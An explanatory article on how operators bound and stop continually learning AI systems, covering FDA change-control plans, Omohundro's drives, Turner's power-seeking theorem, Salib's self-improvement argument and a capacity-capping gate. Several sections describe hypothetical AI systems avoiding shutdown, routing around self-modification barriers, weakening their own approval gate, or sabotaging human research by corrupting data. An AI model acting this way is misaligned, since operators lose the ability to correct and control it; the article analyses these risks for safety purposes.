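# Bounds and stopping conditions for learning systems: how operator limits are set and how they erode

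## What are operator limits and stopping conditions in a system that keeps learning?

An operator limit is a restriction on an AI system set by its operator, the person or organisation running it. It may restrict what the system does, what can change in it, how long it runs or what resources it uses. A stopping condition is a stated test that, when met, ends a task, a training run or the operation of the whole system. Both are common in engineering. An oven has a maximum temperature, for example, and a batch job on a server has a time-out.

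Operator limits and stopping conditions are harder to set for some AI systems because they keep learning after people have begun to use them. The operator retrains them on fresh data, or they build up a memory of past work, or (more rarely) they revise their own code. An operator might set a limit in January and by June be running a rather different system under it, perhaps without anyone having checked whether the limit still holds. *Erosion* is a decline, over successive rounds of learning, in how reliably an operator limit holds, when the operator has not decided to relax it.

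### The parts of a learning system, and what can change in them

Four parts are enough to describe most such systems. The *objective* is the quantity the system learns to increase, such as correct diagnoses, sales or points in a game. What the operator wants is often hard to measure, so the objective tends to be a measurable stand-in, or *proxy*. *Constraints* are conditions the system has to respect even when breaking them would raise the objective. The *update rule* determines how experience changes the system, and an *update* is any lasting change it produces. A *gate*, if there is one, accepts or rejects a proposed update before it takes effect.

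Let *s*ₜ be everything that persists in the system at version *t*, and *d*ₜ the new data. The update rule *U* proposes a candidate, *s′* = *U*(*s*ₜ, *d*ₜ), usually one that scores better on the objective. If the gate accepts it, *s*ₜ₊₁ = *s′*. If not, *s*ₜ₊₁ = *s*ₜ. Without a gate, every candidate goes into service. A constraint can be outside *s*ₜ, for instance in separate software that blocks forbidden actions, or inside it, as an instruction or a trained habit. The update rule can alter any constraint inside *s*ₜ.

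An *adaptive system* keeps changing its behaviour through learning after it has gone into use, and a *locked system* does not. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) needed this distinction because it reviews medical software before sale, and an adaptive device may later behave differently from the version it reviewed. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, defines a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time for the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same input may produce different outputs before and after a change. The agency splits adaptation into two stages, "learning", in which the algorithm works out how to change, and the "update", in which the new version goes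 live. A change should have to pass a check after the first stage before it moves to the second.

The definition of "locked" doesn't fit language models well. A model that picks its words partly at random can give different answers to the same question even though the model itself hasn't changed. It therefore fails the requirement that the same input always produce the same output, but it meets the requirement that the system not change with use, which is the one that matters for operator limits.

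Lasting changes can also come from sources other than retraining. In *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues separate external changes to a system's parameters, code or resources from changes the system makes to itself. Their scale of self-modification begins with systems that have no memory and in effect start afresh at every input. Further along are systems in which a fixed learning algorithm revises the weights or rules. At the far end are systems that can rewrite any part of their code. Few working systems can do this, because systems with this ability become very unstable.

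Agents built on language models, meaning programs in which the model works in several steps by calling other software, are hard to place at a single point on this scale. The model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) may stay fixed while a file of notes grows or someone adds a new tool. The forum post *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* applies a distinction from control engineering, in which an open-loop system acts without feedback from its results and a closed-loop system uses that feedback and can adjust. A system can look open at one level and be closed at another. The post gives the example of a language model that leaves its own weights alone but changes its behaviour through memory or context. One commenter objects that feeding output back in as input makes a control loop only if an evaluation of that output comes back too. That is correct as a definition, but it is less reassuring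 in practice, because an agent that records which approach worked is supplying the evaluation itself.

Freezing the weights does not lock a system that has memory. Memory also merges the FDA's two stages, because a stored note takes effect the next time the agent reads it, leaving no interval for a gate unless the operator builds one in. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues list persistence, meaning long operation without a reset, as a safety-relevant property, partly because it gives a system more time to drift from its design specifications. They add that some adaptive systems need a limited life or a periodic reset because they may end up malfunctioning.

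### Limits and stops in an invented example

In a hypothetical case, an online shop runs a customer-service agent built on a language model, and the agent may refund at most 50 dollars. The limit appears in the agent's instructions and training examples, but the payment software would pay out any sum. Every week the shop retrains the agent on the ratings customers leave after their conversations, and nobody has said when the retraining will end.

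The 50-dollar rule is a narrow limit on the agent's behaviour. The shop has set no limit on how the agent itself may change. Such a limit could specify which parts of the agent retraining may alter, or how far one version may depart from the last. It could also cap the learner's *capacity*, the richness of the set of functions it can represent, which differs from its *capability*, what it can accomplish.

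Medical devices give a working example of a limit on change. FDA slides explain that under a "predetermined change control plan" a manufacturer describes in advance what the algorithm is meant to become as it learns and how it will get there, and assesses the impact. The agency issued its final guidance on these plans on 4 December 2024, according to an FDA webinar. The trade publication Healthcare Dive reported at the time that AI devices on the market were still locked. The plans therefore gave locked products a controlled way to change, and they do not draw on experience of restricting products that were already learning freely.

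*Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* proposes a much blunter limit, a moratorium on autonomous systems with no human in the loop, especially AI that improves itself or trains other AI. The post gives no derivation for its guess that this would make people "20% safer", and it concedes that two open-loop systems can easily combine into a closed one.

The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system also covers continued learning, with the phrase "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" in the consolidated text reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. For high-risk systems that continue to learn, the European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A recital on AI Act Explorer presents monitoring after sale as the way to catch risks from continued learning sooner. Developers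 can meet the requirement on feedback loops without setting a date or score at which learning ends.

The shop also has no limits on time or resources. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe a planning program that falls into an infinite loop and takes up more and more resources. An operator can limit the computation, but then the program can no longer do some of its tasks. In the shop, the scarce resource is money. If the agent handles 10,000 complaints a week and pays 50 dollars on each, it spends half a million dollars a week without breaking its limit.

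Stopping conditions raise a further difficulty, because "stop" can refer to quite different events. The conditions below are ones the shop might adopt.

| What ends | A possible condition | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A task | The customer confirms that the problem is solved, or 20 minutes pass | Every other conversation, and the weekly retraining |
| Training | Average ratings have not risen for eight weeks | The agent serves customers in its latest version, and any memory it has keeps growing |
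| Operation | More than 1 in 1,000 requests for over 50 dollars ends in a payment above the limit | Retraining on stored conversations, unless the shop halts that too |

None of these rules implies another. An agent that closes each conversation promptly may still be on its two-hundredth round of retraining. Ending the retraining does not fix a fault in the last version, which will keep handling complaints until the shop switches it off. And if the shop switches the agent off on Friday, an automatic training job may still have a new version ready on Monday.

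"Training" can mean one weekly run or the whole series of runs. In the example, each run ends once the computer has worked through that week's ratings, but the series has no end, and the series as a whole determines what the agent will be like in a year.

An off switch makes stopping possible, but it isn't a stopping condition, because someone still has to decide what measurement should lead to its use. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call a system "interruptible" if it has a command or an option for switching it off. The shop could presumably shut its agent down, but it hasn't stated what would lead it to do so.

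### Telling erosion from other failures

To tell whether a limit is eroding, the operator needs a measurement that stays the same from version to version. Suppose the shop writes a fixed set of test conversations in which customers press for more than 50 dollars, and let *p*ₜ be the probability that version *t* keeps to the limit in such a conversation. The limit erodes if *p*ₜ falls over successive updates without the shop having decided to loosen it. If the shop instead counted breaches in conversations with real customers, a rise might mean only that the customers had become pushier.

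A limit can fail its purpose without eroding if the operator wrote it badly. "At most 50 dollars" leaves unclear whether the limit applies per payment, per order or per customer, and whether it covers vouchers. An agent that pays 50 dollars three times over one broken kettle has arguably complied, and so has one that hands out a 200-dollar voucher. If an agent discovers the voucher only after months of retraining, the shop's accounts will show losses rising week by week, just as they would with erosion, even though *p*ₜ may not have changed. The shop has to rewrite the rule, because restoring last year's version of the agent would only postpone the problem.

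Single failures are harder to tell apart from erosion, at least from a few observations. If *p*ₜ stays at 0.999 and 2,000 customers a week ask for more than 50 dollars, the shop should expect about two breaches every week even without erosion, so a single breach is poor evidence of it. If *p*ₜ slips to 0.99, the shop should expect about twenty. A clean result on a test set of 100 conversations is also poor evidence against such a slip, because at 0.99 the chance of seeing no breach in 100 independent trials is about 37 per cent.

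An operator can also relax a limit deliberately. If the shop raises the limit to 75 dollars for the holidays, the agent's new behaviour follows that decision, and a test against the old figure no longer measures anything useful. Deliberate relaxation can be hard to distinguish from erosion. Approving a new version because its ratings are better is not a decision to relax the refund limit, so if that version keeps to the limit less often, that is still erosion. But a manager who sees *p*ₜ fall and accepts it because customers are happier has probably decided to relax the limit, even if nobody wrote the decision down.

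### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised the worry that learning machines could escape their makers' control as early as December 1959, in a lecture in Chicago. *Science* published the text the following May. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) draws its main evidence from programs that play checkers. The simplest kind scores each possible move by a fixed weighting of factors such as pieces gained and mobility. A learning program stops to review past games and changes the weights to those that best fit the wins. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such programs could clearly beat the people who had programmed them, and so escaped "the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

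That inference is shaky, since a person who loses to a program at checkers can still turn it off. Wiener's argument about information is stronger. He pointed out that people control a machine by feedback, so they need to know what it is doing while there is still time to act. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who cannot stand because his muscles work but send back no sense of position. Similarly, an operator with a working switch may not know when to use it until it is too late. In Wiener's example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Production has no definite end point of the kind that a single bottle has. This could happen with a machine that doesn't learn, but learning makes the owner's position worse because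 his understanding of the machine also goes out of date.

Arthur Samuel of IBM answered Wiener in *Science* that September. Samuel had written a checkers program that learned from its wins and losses and began to beat him quite early on, according to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote in his reply, quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that, apart from occasional malfunctions, a machine puts out only what someone has put in, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer specified. Wiener had already attacked the assumption that machines produce only what people put in, because people take it to mean that a machine must always remain open to human interference. Samuel (1981) was still critical in draft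 comments on an earlier Wiener paper, calling Wiener's later fears "almost paranoid" and largely unjustified, and complaining that Wiener's followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings".

Samuel's and Wiener's positions are more compatible than their tone suggests. Samuel's claim is about where a machine's behaviour comes from, and the refund agent example supports it. The shop chose the ratings, the weekly schedule and the update rule, and the agent's later behaviour follows from those choices and the data. If its refunds creep past 50 dollars, the shop is at fault. Wiener's claim is about timing, and it holds even if the shop is responsible, because the shop can write every rule in the process and still learn of the result only after the money is gone.

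## Why does capability keep growing when neither the objective nor the learner is bounded?

Wiener's bottle factory had no stopping condition, and neither does the refund agent's weekly retraining. Systems like these can keep gaining capability for two different reasons. A system may seek capability because it would help it reach its goal, or the training process may add capability each round regardless of what the system seeks, if anything. The refund agent gains capability in the second way, since it has no say in whether the shop retrains it. Writers often call both "self-improvement", but they depend on different assumptions, and an operator would need different limits for each.

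### Capability as a means to a goal

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the best-known argument that AI systems will seek capability. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, held that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and gather resources. He called these tendencies drives, by which he meant only that they will be there "unless explicitly counteracted". A ten-minute talk he gave in March 2008, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), applies the idea to a robot built only to play chess. Omohundro doesn't number his premises, but the case for self-improvement seems to need these:

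1. The system has a goal, and it takes the actions that it predicts will serve that goal best.
2. Those actions include changes to its own software or hardware.
3. A change that makes the system more efficient, or quicker to learn, pays off for the whole of its future.
4. This is true of almost any goal.
5. The benefit is greater than the cost, including the risk that the change goes wrong.

If these premises hold, the system will improve itself when it can, and the same reasoning applies after each improvement. Nothing in the premises ends this process. The chess robot's goal doesn't end it either, because the robot can always win one more game and so always gains from playing better. If the robot could finish its job, it would presumably run out of reasons to improve eventually, although whether a ceiling on the objective has that effect is a harder question.

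Omohundro thought that most operator limits would fail against such a system. An operator might keep the robot away from its own machine code, or give it an aversion to changing itself. He expected the robot to treat either measure as a problem to solve, for instance by building a second program to run the modified computations, or by adding a new software layer and making its changes there. He concluded that trying to prevent self-improvement was "a hopeless task". That conclusion goes further than his premises allow. They imply that the system has a reason to look for a way round the barrier, but whether it finds one depends on how capable it already is, and a weak system will stay behind an ordinary file permission whatever its goal.

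Bostrom (2012), in *The superintelligent will*, generalized this point as the *instrumental convergence* thesis, which holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because those are useful for so many ends. He paired it with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds (with some caveats) that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Without orthogonality, convergence would matter less, since intelligent systems might all have modest goals. Convergence still has exceptions. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, or to be as unintelligent as possible. An operator might want something close to the first of these goals.

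### What the power-seeking theorem proves

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a related result for Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). Such a process consists of states, actions and the probability that each action leads to each state. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count.

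The power of a state *s*, in their sense, is how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions *R*:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can expect to collect starting from *s*, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and can't change that reward. The fraction turns a total into an amount per step. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has power 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has power 2/3, the average value of the larger of two such numbers.

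The theorem is about what "most" reward functions make optimal. To define "most", Turner and colleagues shuffle a reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way and count how many of the resulting functions favour each outcome. Suppose a robot can end up in any of four situations, one of which is shutdown, and then stays there for good. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four situations in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so in the other 18 a robot that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future will avoid shutdown. With thousands of possible end states, as in the video game Pac-Man, the share that favours "game over" becomes tiny.

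The assumptions are strong. The process has finitely many states, the agent observes them fully, and its policy is optimal, which learned policies rarely are. The theorem's broadest version covers only agents that maximise average reward, and it requires that the larger set of outcomes contain a copy of the smaller one. Counting shuffles also gives every assignment of rewards the same weight, whereas designers choose rewards deliberately and might choose one of the 6. Turner and colleagues grant this but reply that it may still be hard to specify a reward that creates no bad incentive to seek power. They also state that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power.

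Seeking power is also not optimal by definition. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can take a path that leads to three end states (power 3/4) or one that leads to only two of them (power 2/3). The path with more power is a detour for most reward functions, and with random rewards it is optimal only a third of the time.

This theorem also doesn't cover growing capability, because an agent with an optimal policy has nothing left to learn. It concerns the options an agent has in the world, not how the agent gets better at using them. An appendix to the paper comes closer, describing an agent that faces five end states, two of which can each be reached only by a single action hidden among an astronomical number of others. If rewards are again random numbers between 0 and 1, the agent can expect a reward of 1/2 while it acts at random, 3/4 once it knows how to reach three of the end states,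 and 5/6 once it knows how to reach all five. Better knowledge therefore helps on average across goals, as Omohundro assumed.

With the same numbers, each further option adds less to the expected best reward. That reward is *n*/(*n* + 1) with *n* known options, so if learning about each further option costs 0.001, the agent should stop at 31. It stops this early partly because rewards have a ceiling. If rewards instead follow an exponential distribution with the same average, which has no ceiling, the agent should continue to about 500. A positive cost ends the growth in both cases, but much later when rewards have no ceiling. Omohundro's premise about costs therefore matters a good deal, but neither his talk nor the theorem gives figures for those costs.

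### Would an AI have reason not to improve itself?

Omohundro saw that self-improvement could be dangerous for the system doing it. If a change subtly altered the system's goals, the system would behave badly by the standard of its present goals for the rest of its future. He inferred that such systems would study themselves closely and deliberate before changing themselves.

The law professor Peter Salib drew a much stronger conclusion from the same worry. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argued that the standard reasons for people to fear a more capable AI are also reasons for an AI to fear its own improved successor. He points out that "fear" can be a metaphor here, because the argument applies to any system that acts as if it had such reasons.

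His example is an AI that makes paper clips and considers building a better AI to do the same. If it gives the successor a different goal, it creates a rival for resources. Giving the successor the same goal may not help, because if each AI is rewarded only for the clips it makes itself, the two would still compete. The AI could try to avoid this by tying both systems to the same reward signal, or by retraining itself instead of building a successor.

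Salib answers that the AI may not value what its training rewarded. Experiments have shown this problem, called goal misgeneralisation. In one he cites, researchers trained an AI in a virtual environment to open chests with keys, and rewarded it only for opening chests. Chests always outnumbered keys in training, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Similarly, an AI rewarded for making paper clips might come to value bending metal, while a successor trained on the same objective might discover casting and value that instead. The successor would make more clips, but the original, which values bending, would consider it a failure. The original could not simply copy its goal into the successor, because the goal is spread across billions of parameters that nobody can yet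 interpret.

Whether an AI holds back would then depend on the order in which it gains the ability to recognise this danger, to improve itself and to align a successor with its own goals. Salib considers all six orders. If alignment comes before self-improvement, nothing holds the AI back. He thinks it far more likely that recognising the danger comes first and alignment last, because recognising the danger is the easiest of the three and anyone who could solve the harder problems would already have to understand it. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". Competition between AIs might undo the restraint, but he suggests they could cooperate more easily than people do, because they could show one another their code and there may be few of them.

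The argument usefully corrects the idea that self-improvement is automatically in a system's interest, but its force depends on the size of the gain. Suppose the AI achieves 1 unit of its goal if it stays unchanged, *G* units if it improves and keeps its goal, and nothing if its successor has a different goal. If *q* is the chance that the goal survives, improvement has the higher expected value whenever *q* × *G* is more than 1. The AI therefore needs to be about 91 per cent sure of its successor for a 10 per cent gain, more than 50 per cent sure for a doubling, and just over 1 per cent sure for a hundredfold gain. An objective with no upper limit leaves room for gains of that size, so the AI can judge a change worthwhile even when its goal is unlikely to survive.

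The risk also varies with the kind of change. Salib accepts that running the same system on faster hardware is "relatively limited and low-risk", although he thinks even this might produce new goals. Adding a tool or a page of notes is presumably less risky than retraining. So his reply is more convincing for retraining than for the small changes that a language-model agent can most easily make to itself.

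Salib also notes that people may keep improving AI directly, or with narrow tools that have no grasp of their own goals, and this exception matters more for operators. An AI's reluctance then matters only if the AI can act on it. Salib speculates that capable AIs might sabotage human research, for example by corrupting data or planting bugs. Ordinarily, though, an operator retrains a system on a schedule, and neither Omohundro's argument nor Salib's has much bearing on what happens.

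### Growth through locally justified edits

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) examines whether a learner can still learn if it changes itself whenever a change promises an immediate gain in utility, the quantity it uses to judge changes. In the model, the learner makes a change only if it can formally prove, from its finite evidence, that the change raises utility at once. The model does not need to assume that the learner wants power or thinks about its future.

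In statistical learning theory, a class of prediction rules is *PAC learnable* (short for "probably approximately correct") if a finite number of examples is enough for a learner to get within any chosen margin of the best rule in the class, with a chosen probability such as 95 per cent. That number may depend on the margin and the probability, but it must be enough for every process that might generate the examples.

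The *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures the capacity of a class of rules by the size of the largest set of cases that the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes from this number upwards" have VC dimension 1. They can label any single number yes or no, but given two numbers, none of them labels the smaller yes and the larger no. If a class can label some set of 100 cases in every possible way, a perfect fit to those 100 is no evidence that the learner has found a pattern, because some rule in the class would have fitted random labels just as well.

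The paper's worked example is a learner that sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two groups by the sign of a polynomial. At degree *d* its VC dimension is *d* + 1. In each round the learner may raise the degree by one if that increases its utility. Every degree-3 polynomial is also a degree-4 polynomial whose top coefficient is zero, so the best available fit never gets worse and each step looks justified on the evidence. But if coin tosses decided the labels of 20 examples, the learner could fit all 20 perfectly at degree 19 and would still be wrong half the time on new cases.

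Wang and colleagues define the *policy-reachable family* as every prediction rule in every class the learner could reach by following its own procedure for accepting edits. Their main theorem is that this family is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. In that case, a standard bound on the gap between measured and true error covers every rule the learner might pick on the way. If the dimension is infinite, the family can label arbitrarily large sets of cases in every possible way, and no number of examples is enough for every process. For example, each polynomial class has a finite VC dimension but their union does not, and setting a maximum degree restores the guarantee.

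An operator who checks the capacity of each version of a learner separately can miss the capacity of the whole family of rules the learner can reach. In an extreme case, the learner holds exactly one fixed rule at any time, so every version has VC dimension 0. But if it can swap that rule for any other, the family it can reach has unlimited capacity.

Only some edits enlarge the family of rules a learner can represent. Extra network layers or a bigger retrieval memory may do so, whereas a new learning rate changes only how the learner searches. Wang and colleagues compare the polynomial learner to a coding agent that keeps revising its own templates, planner and checking routine until it passes a visible set of tests. Each revision helps with those tests, but the set of programs the agent can reach may grow faster than the evidence about them.

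The main theorem alone doesn't prove that such a learner will grow without end. The proof also assumes that some edit is always available that raises capacity without worsening the fit, and that the utility includes an explicit bonus for capacity. Without the bonus, the polynomial learner with its 20 fixed examples would stop by degree 19, since it cannot improve on a perfect fit, though fresh data with noisy labels could start it growing again. For a utility without the bonus, the paper claims only that a policy which permits capacity to increase *can* cross the boundary unless something caps it. A bonus might come from instrumental reasoning, because a system that valued capability as a means would act as if it had one, but the paper doesn't make that connection.

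The growth in this proof is also in capacity. Capability may well fall, because the learner ends up with a huge range of possible rules and too little evidence to choose between them. An operator might therefore see a system that keeps getting larger and scoring better on familiar tests but has stopped learning anything that holds up on new cases.

### The Two-Gate rule

Wang and colleagues propose a gate with two requirements. First, a new version must reduce measured error on a validation set (cases kept apart from training) by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the largest plausible difference between measured and true error for any rule in the permitted family, and τ is the real improvement the operator requires. The ε counts twice because the old version may look worse than it is while the new one looks better than it is. The second requirement caps capacity by keeping every new class inside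 a family that the operator fixed in advance and whose VC dimension is at most *K*.

With high probability, each accepted edit then lowers the true error by at least τ, so the gate can accept at most (*R*₀ − *R*\*)/τ edits, where *R*₀ is the starting error and *R*\* is the lowest error in the permitted family. With *R*₀ = 0.30, *R*\* = 0.10 and τ = 0.02, the maximum is 0.20/0.02 = 10 edits. An operator usually won't know *R*\*, but it can't be below zero, so the gate in this example can accept no more than 0.30/0.02 = 15 edits.

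The rule therefore implies that changes to the system will eventually stop, though not when. After the last edit passes, the learner can keep proposing more forever. This limit follows from the rule itself, so nobody has to decide when the system is good enough.

The difficulty is the size of ε. Up to a constant factor it equals the square root of (*K* + log(1/δ))/*n*, where *n* is the number of validation cases and δ the accepted chance of error. With the constant set to 1, a capacity of 100, a δ of 0.05 and 10,000 validation cases, ε comes to about 0.10. A new version must then show a gain of 0.22, although the whole improvement available is only 0.20. Even an edit that went straight to the best reachable rule would fail unless the validation cases happened to flatter it. More cases help slowly:

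| Validation cases | ε | Required gain (2ε + τ) | Smallest passing gains that fit into 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 0.032 | 0.084 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 4 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.026 | 7 |

The margin is wide because the rule lets the operator reuse the same validation cases for any number of edits, including edits that respond to earlier results. With 10,000 cases, an operator who tested a single rule, chosen before anyone looked at the cases, could work with an ε of about 0.014, so most of the 0.10 is due to reuse.

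A different limit in the paper applies when the class stays fixed and the learner changes only how it trains. It caps the sum of the step sizes by which training adjusts the weights. With the other constants in the bound set to 1 and 10,000 training examples, a sum of 1 keeps the expected difference between true and training error below 0.0006. A sum of 5 allows 0.15, and at 7 the bound is above 1 and no longer informative. The limit could serve as a stopping condition for training, but the proof doesn't cover learners that choose their steps in response to the training examples, as many adaptive learners do.

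Operators can also set limits too tightly. Wang and colleagues prove that a learner with fixed, finite persistent memory can fail to learn a threshold rule, which answers "yes" to every number at or above a cutoff, when the numbers have no upper limit. This can happen even though the class of threshold rules has a VC dimension of only 1.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The theorem and the Two-Gate rule both assume that all examples come independently from one unchanging process. A deployed adaptive system tends to break this assumption because its behaviour changes the data it receives. Once the refund agent becomes more generous, for example, it attracts different customers, and last month's validation cases no longer represent them. Wang and colleagues accept that changing or interactive data would need other mathematical tools. They expect a bound on the reachable family to remain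 useful there, which is plausible, but they do not prove it.

VC bounds also describe the worst case, and large neural networks routinely do far better. For a network with a capacity of one billion, the formula above would require about 100 billion validation cases to reach an ε of 0.10, yet people train and test such networks successfully with far fewer. An infinite VC dimension means that the learner will fail on some process, but an operator's actual data may come from a very different one. Wang and colleagues answer that a self-modifying model differs from a fixed large one because it can keep accepting increases in capacity. That is a fair reason for caution, but it leaves the operator of a language-model agent with a cap that is hard to compute and, if computed from standard bounds, would probably rule out every change. Wang and colleagues consider the main open problem to be finding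 practical measures of capacity that stay valid when an agent changes several parts of itself at once.

For safety, the larger gap is that limiting capacity does not limit dangerous capability. A system of very low capacity can do great damage if one of its few actions is to empty a bank account, and a cap on what the learner can represent does not restrict the tools, money or permissions that someone connects to it. The validation gate measures only average error on one task. If the shop scores its agent on how well it predicts customer ratings, an edit could pass both gates and also make the agent more willing to pay out 200 dollars, because neither gate tests the refund limit. The rule protects learning, so an operator who cares about a particular limit has to test for it separately.

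### Guarding the gate

The Two-Gate guarantee holds only while the gate stays intact, so in the notation used for the refund agent, the gate has to be outside *s*ₜ, the part of the system that updates can change. If the learner can edit the rule that approves edits, weakening that rule may be the quickest way to raise its utility, because a looser rule lets through changes that a strict one would block. Omohundro's chess robot would weaken the rule deliberately, but a search procedure that tries edits and keeps the ones that score well could also do so without planning to.

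Wang and colleagues list three ways the operator can protect the gate: make it impossible to change, have something outside the system enforce it, or apply a further gate to any edit of it. The last starts a regress, because the further gate needs guarding too. They propose requiring every edit of the approval rule to come with proof that the reachable family stays within its cap, but they say they have not solved the problem. Their proposal also requires the system to establish what its own later versions will be able to reach, and there are limits on what any program can decide about another.

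Enforcement from outside is the most practical of the three, but people still control the settings. The guarantee requires the operator to fix *K*, ε, τ and the permitted family before looking at the validation results. If someone adjusts them afterwards, the guarantee no longer holds without fresh cases or a special procedure for reusing old ones. With 10,000 cases, the setting required for the guarantee rejects almost every improvement, so the shop's engineers would soon have a strong reason to lower it.

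## Does a capped objective make a system stop?

An operator can cap a system's objective as well as its capacity, so that the system gains nothing by doing more than the job requires. Making 1,000 paperclips is a capped objective, unlike that of Omohundro's chess robot, which can always win another game. A system with a capped objective may still keep working after the job is done. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, describes such a machine while discussing Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The machine makes its 1,000 paperclips, then uses every resource and trick it has to make sure that there really are 1,000 and that its sensors had no faults.

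### The machine that keeps counting

Suppose the machine scores 1 if it has made exactly 1,000 paperclips and 0 if it hasn't. When it finishes, there is a 0.99 chance that the number is right, so its expected score is 0.99. Suppose also that each recount, with any correction that follows, halves the remaining doubt. The first recount adds 0.005 to the expected score, the second 0.0025, the third 0.00125, and so on. Although the score is capped at 1, these gains never reach zero, so a machine that maximises its expected score always has a reason to count again.

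Now suppose each recount subtracts a penalty of 0.001 from the machine's score. The first three recounts are still worthwhile, but the fourth would add only 0.000625, so the machine stops after three, with a doubt of 0.00125 remaining. The cap is the same in both versions, so the penalty is what made the machine stop.

Even a tiny penalty is enough to make the machine stop recounting. With a penalty of one millionth per recount, it stops after 13 recounts, only ten more than with a penalty a thousand times larger. Resources that carry no penalty are the greater danger. If the operator penalizes recounts but not the use of equipment or floor space, the machine can reduce its uncertainty by installing more sensors, or by locking the storeroom against anyone who might take a clip. Omohundro's argument about acquiring resources applies to reducing this remaining uncertainty just as it does to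 pursuing an unlimited goal. The operator therefore has to identify every resource in advance and set a penalty for each.

A general penalty for side effects would save the operator from writing that list, but the system can also put a lot of effort into reducing the penalty. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that devotes all its resources to keeping bystanders from noticing it while it does its daily tasks.

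Taylor and colleagues call the wider problem *mild optimisation*, meaning the design of systems that try only as hard as a task requires. They point out that many present systems are mild only because they lack the resources and ability to be anything else. People do build rough versions on purpose. For example, game designers limit how far ahead a chess program searches so that human players have a chance, but they have to know how much searching is right for that game. A general penalty for trying too hard would need a measure of how hard a system is trying, and Taylor and colleagues knew of nobody who had attempted such a penalty.

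### Accepting anything above a threshold

The operator could instead set a threshold for what is good enough. A machine that accepts any option above the threshold is called a *satisficer*, a term that goes back to the economist Herbert Simon. With a threshold of 0.99, the paperclip machine does no recounts, and with 0.999 it does four. It stops in both cases, and the operator doesn't have to specify any penalties.

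Bostrom suggested satisficing for this purpose but acknowledged a flaw. A threshold separates acceptable plans from unacceptable ones but does not rank the acceptable ones. Suppose the job is to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9 per cent probability. Making as many paperclips as physically possible would meet that threshold, and it might be the first plan a clever system considers. Satisficing is therefore safe only if the system finds the easy plans first.

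In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong (2011) argued that a satisficer that can rewrite itself can meet its target extremely easily by turning itself into a maximiser. A maximiser always takes the best decision, so its expected utility is at least as high as a satisficer's. If the satisficer's own plan is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, rewriting is easier. Armstrong concluded that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless the designers have ruled out every variant of this move.

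The argument supports a narrower claim than its title does. It assumes that the system can easily change its own decision rule, and that other agents don't penalise it for being a maximiser (an exception Armstrong mentions himself). It also works only if the system hasn't already met its target in a more ordinary way. If the satisficer can get its ten paperclips from a stationery cupboard, becoming a maximiser is one acceptable plan among many, and the argument gives no reason to expect the system to choose it.

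A commenter on the post gave a case where the satisficer does have to change. Sally, a satisficer who needs an expected 9 paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those, 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5. A maximiser would hold out for the 10 and can expect 9, so Sally meets her target only by becoming a maximiser. Another commenter answered that a satisficer which chose its whole strategy in advance would plan to refuse the 9, without rewriting itself. Armstrong took this as further support, since such a satisficer already acts like a maximiser in that game.

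Much of the dispute comes from two meanings of "satisficer". Armstrong's version puts the threshold, here 9, on the expected number of paperclips. It would accept a one-in-a-million chance of ten million paperclips, because the expected number is 10, though it would almost certainly end up with none. The other version caps the value of the paperclips, so that any number above 9 is worth the same as 9. It rejects the gamble, but it is still a maximiser, and it will keep counting to be surer that it has enough. An operator who writes "good enough" into an objective has to accept one of these faults or find a third definition.

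One proposal in the comments was to require that the expected result never fall below the threshold again. Someone replied that the system could then blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, because without new information its expectation can't fall.

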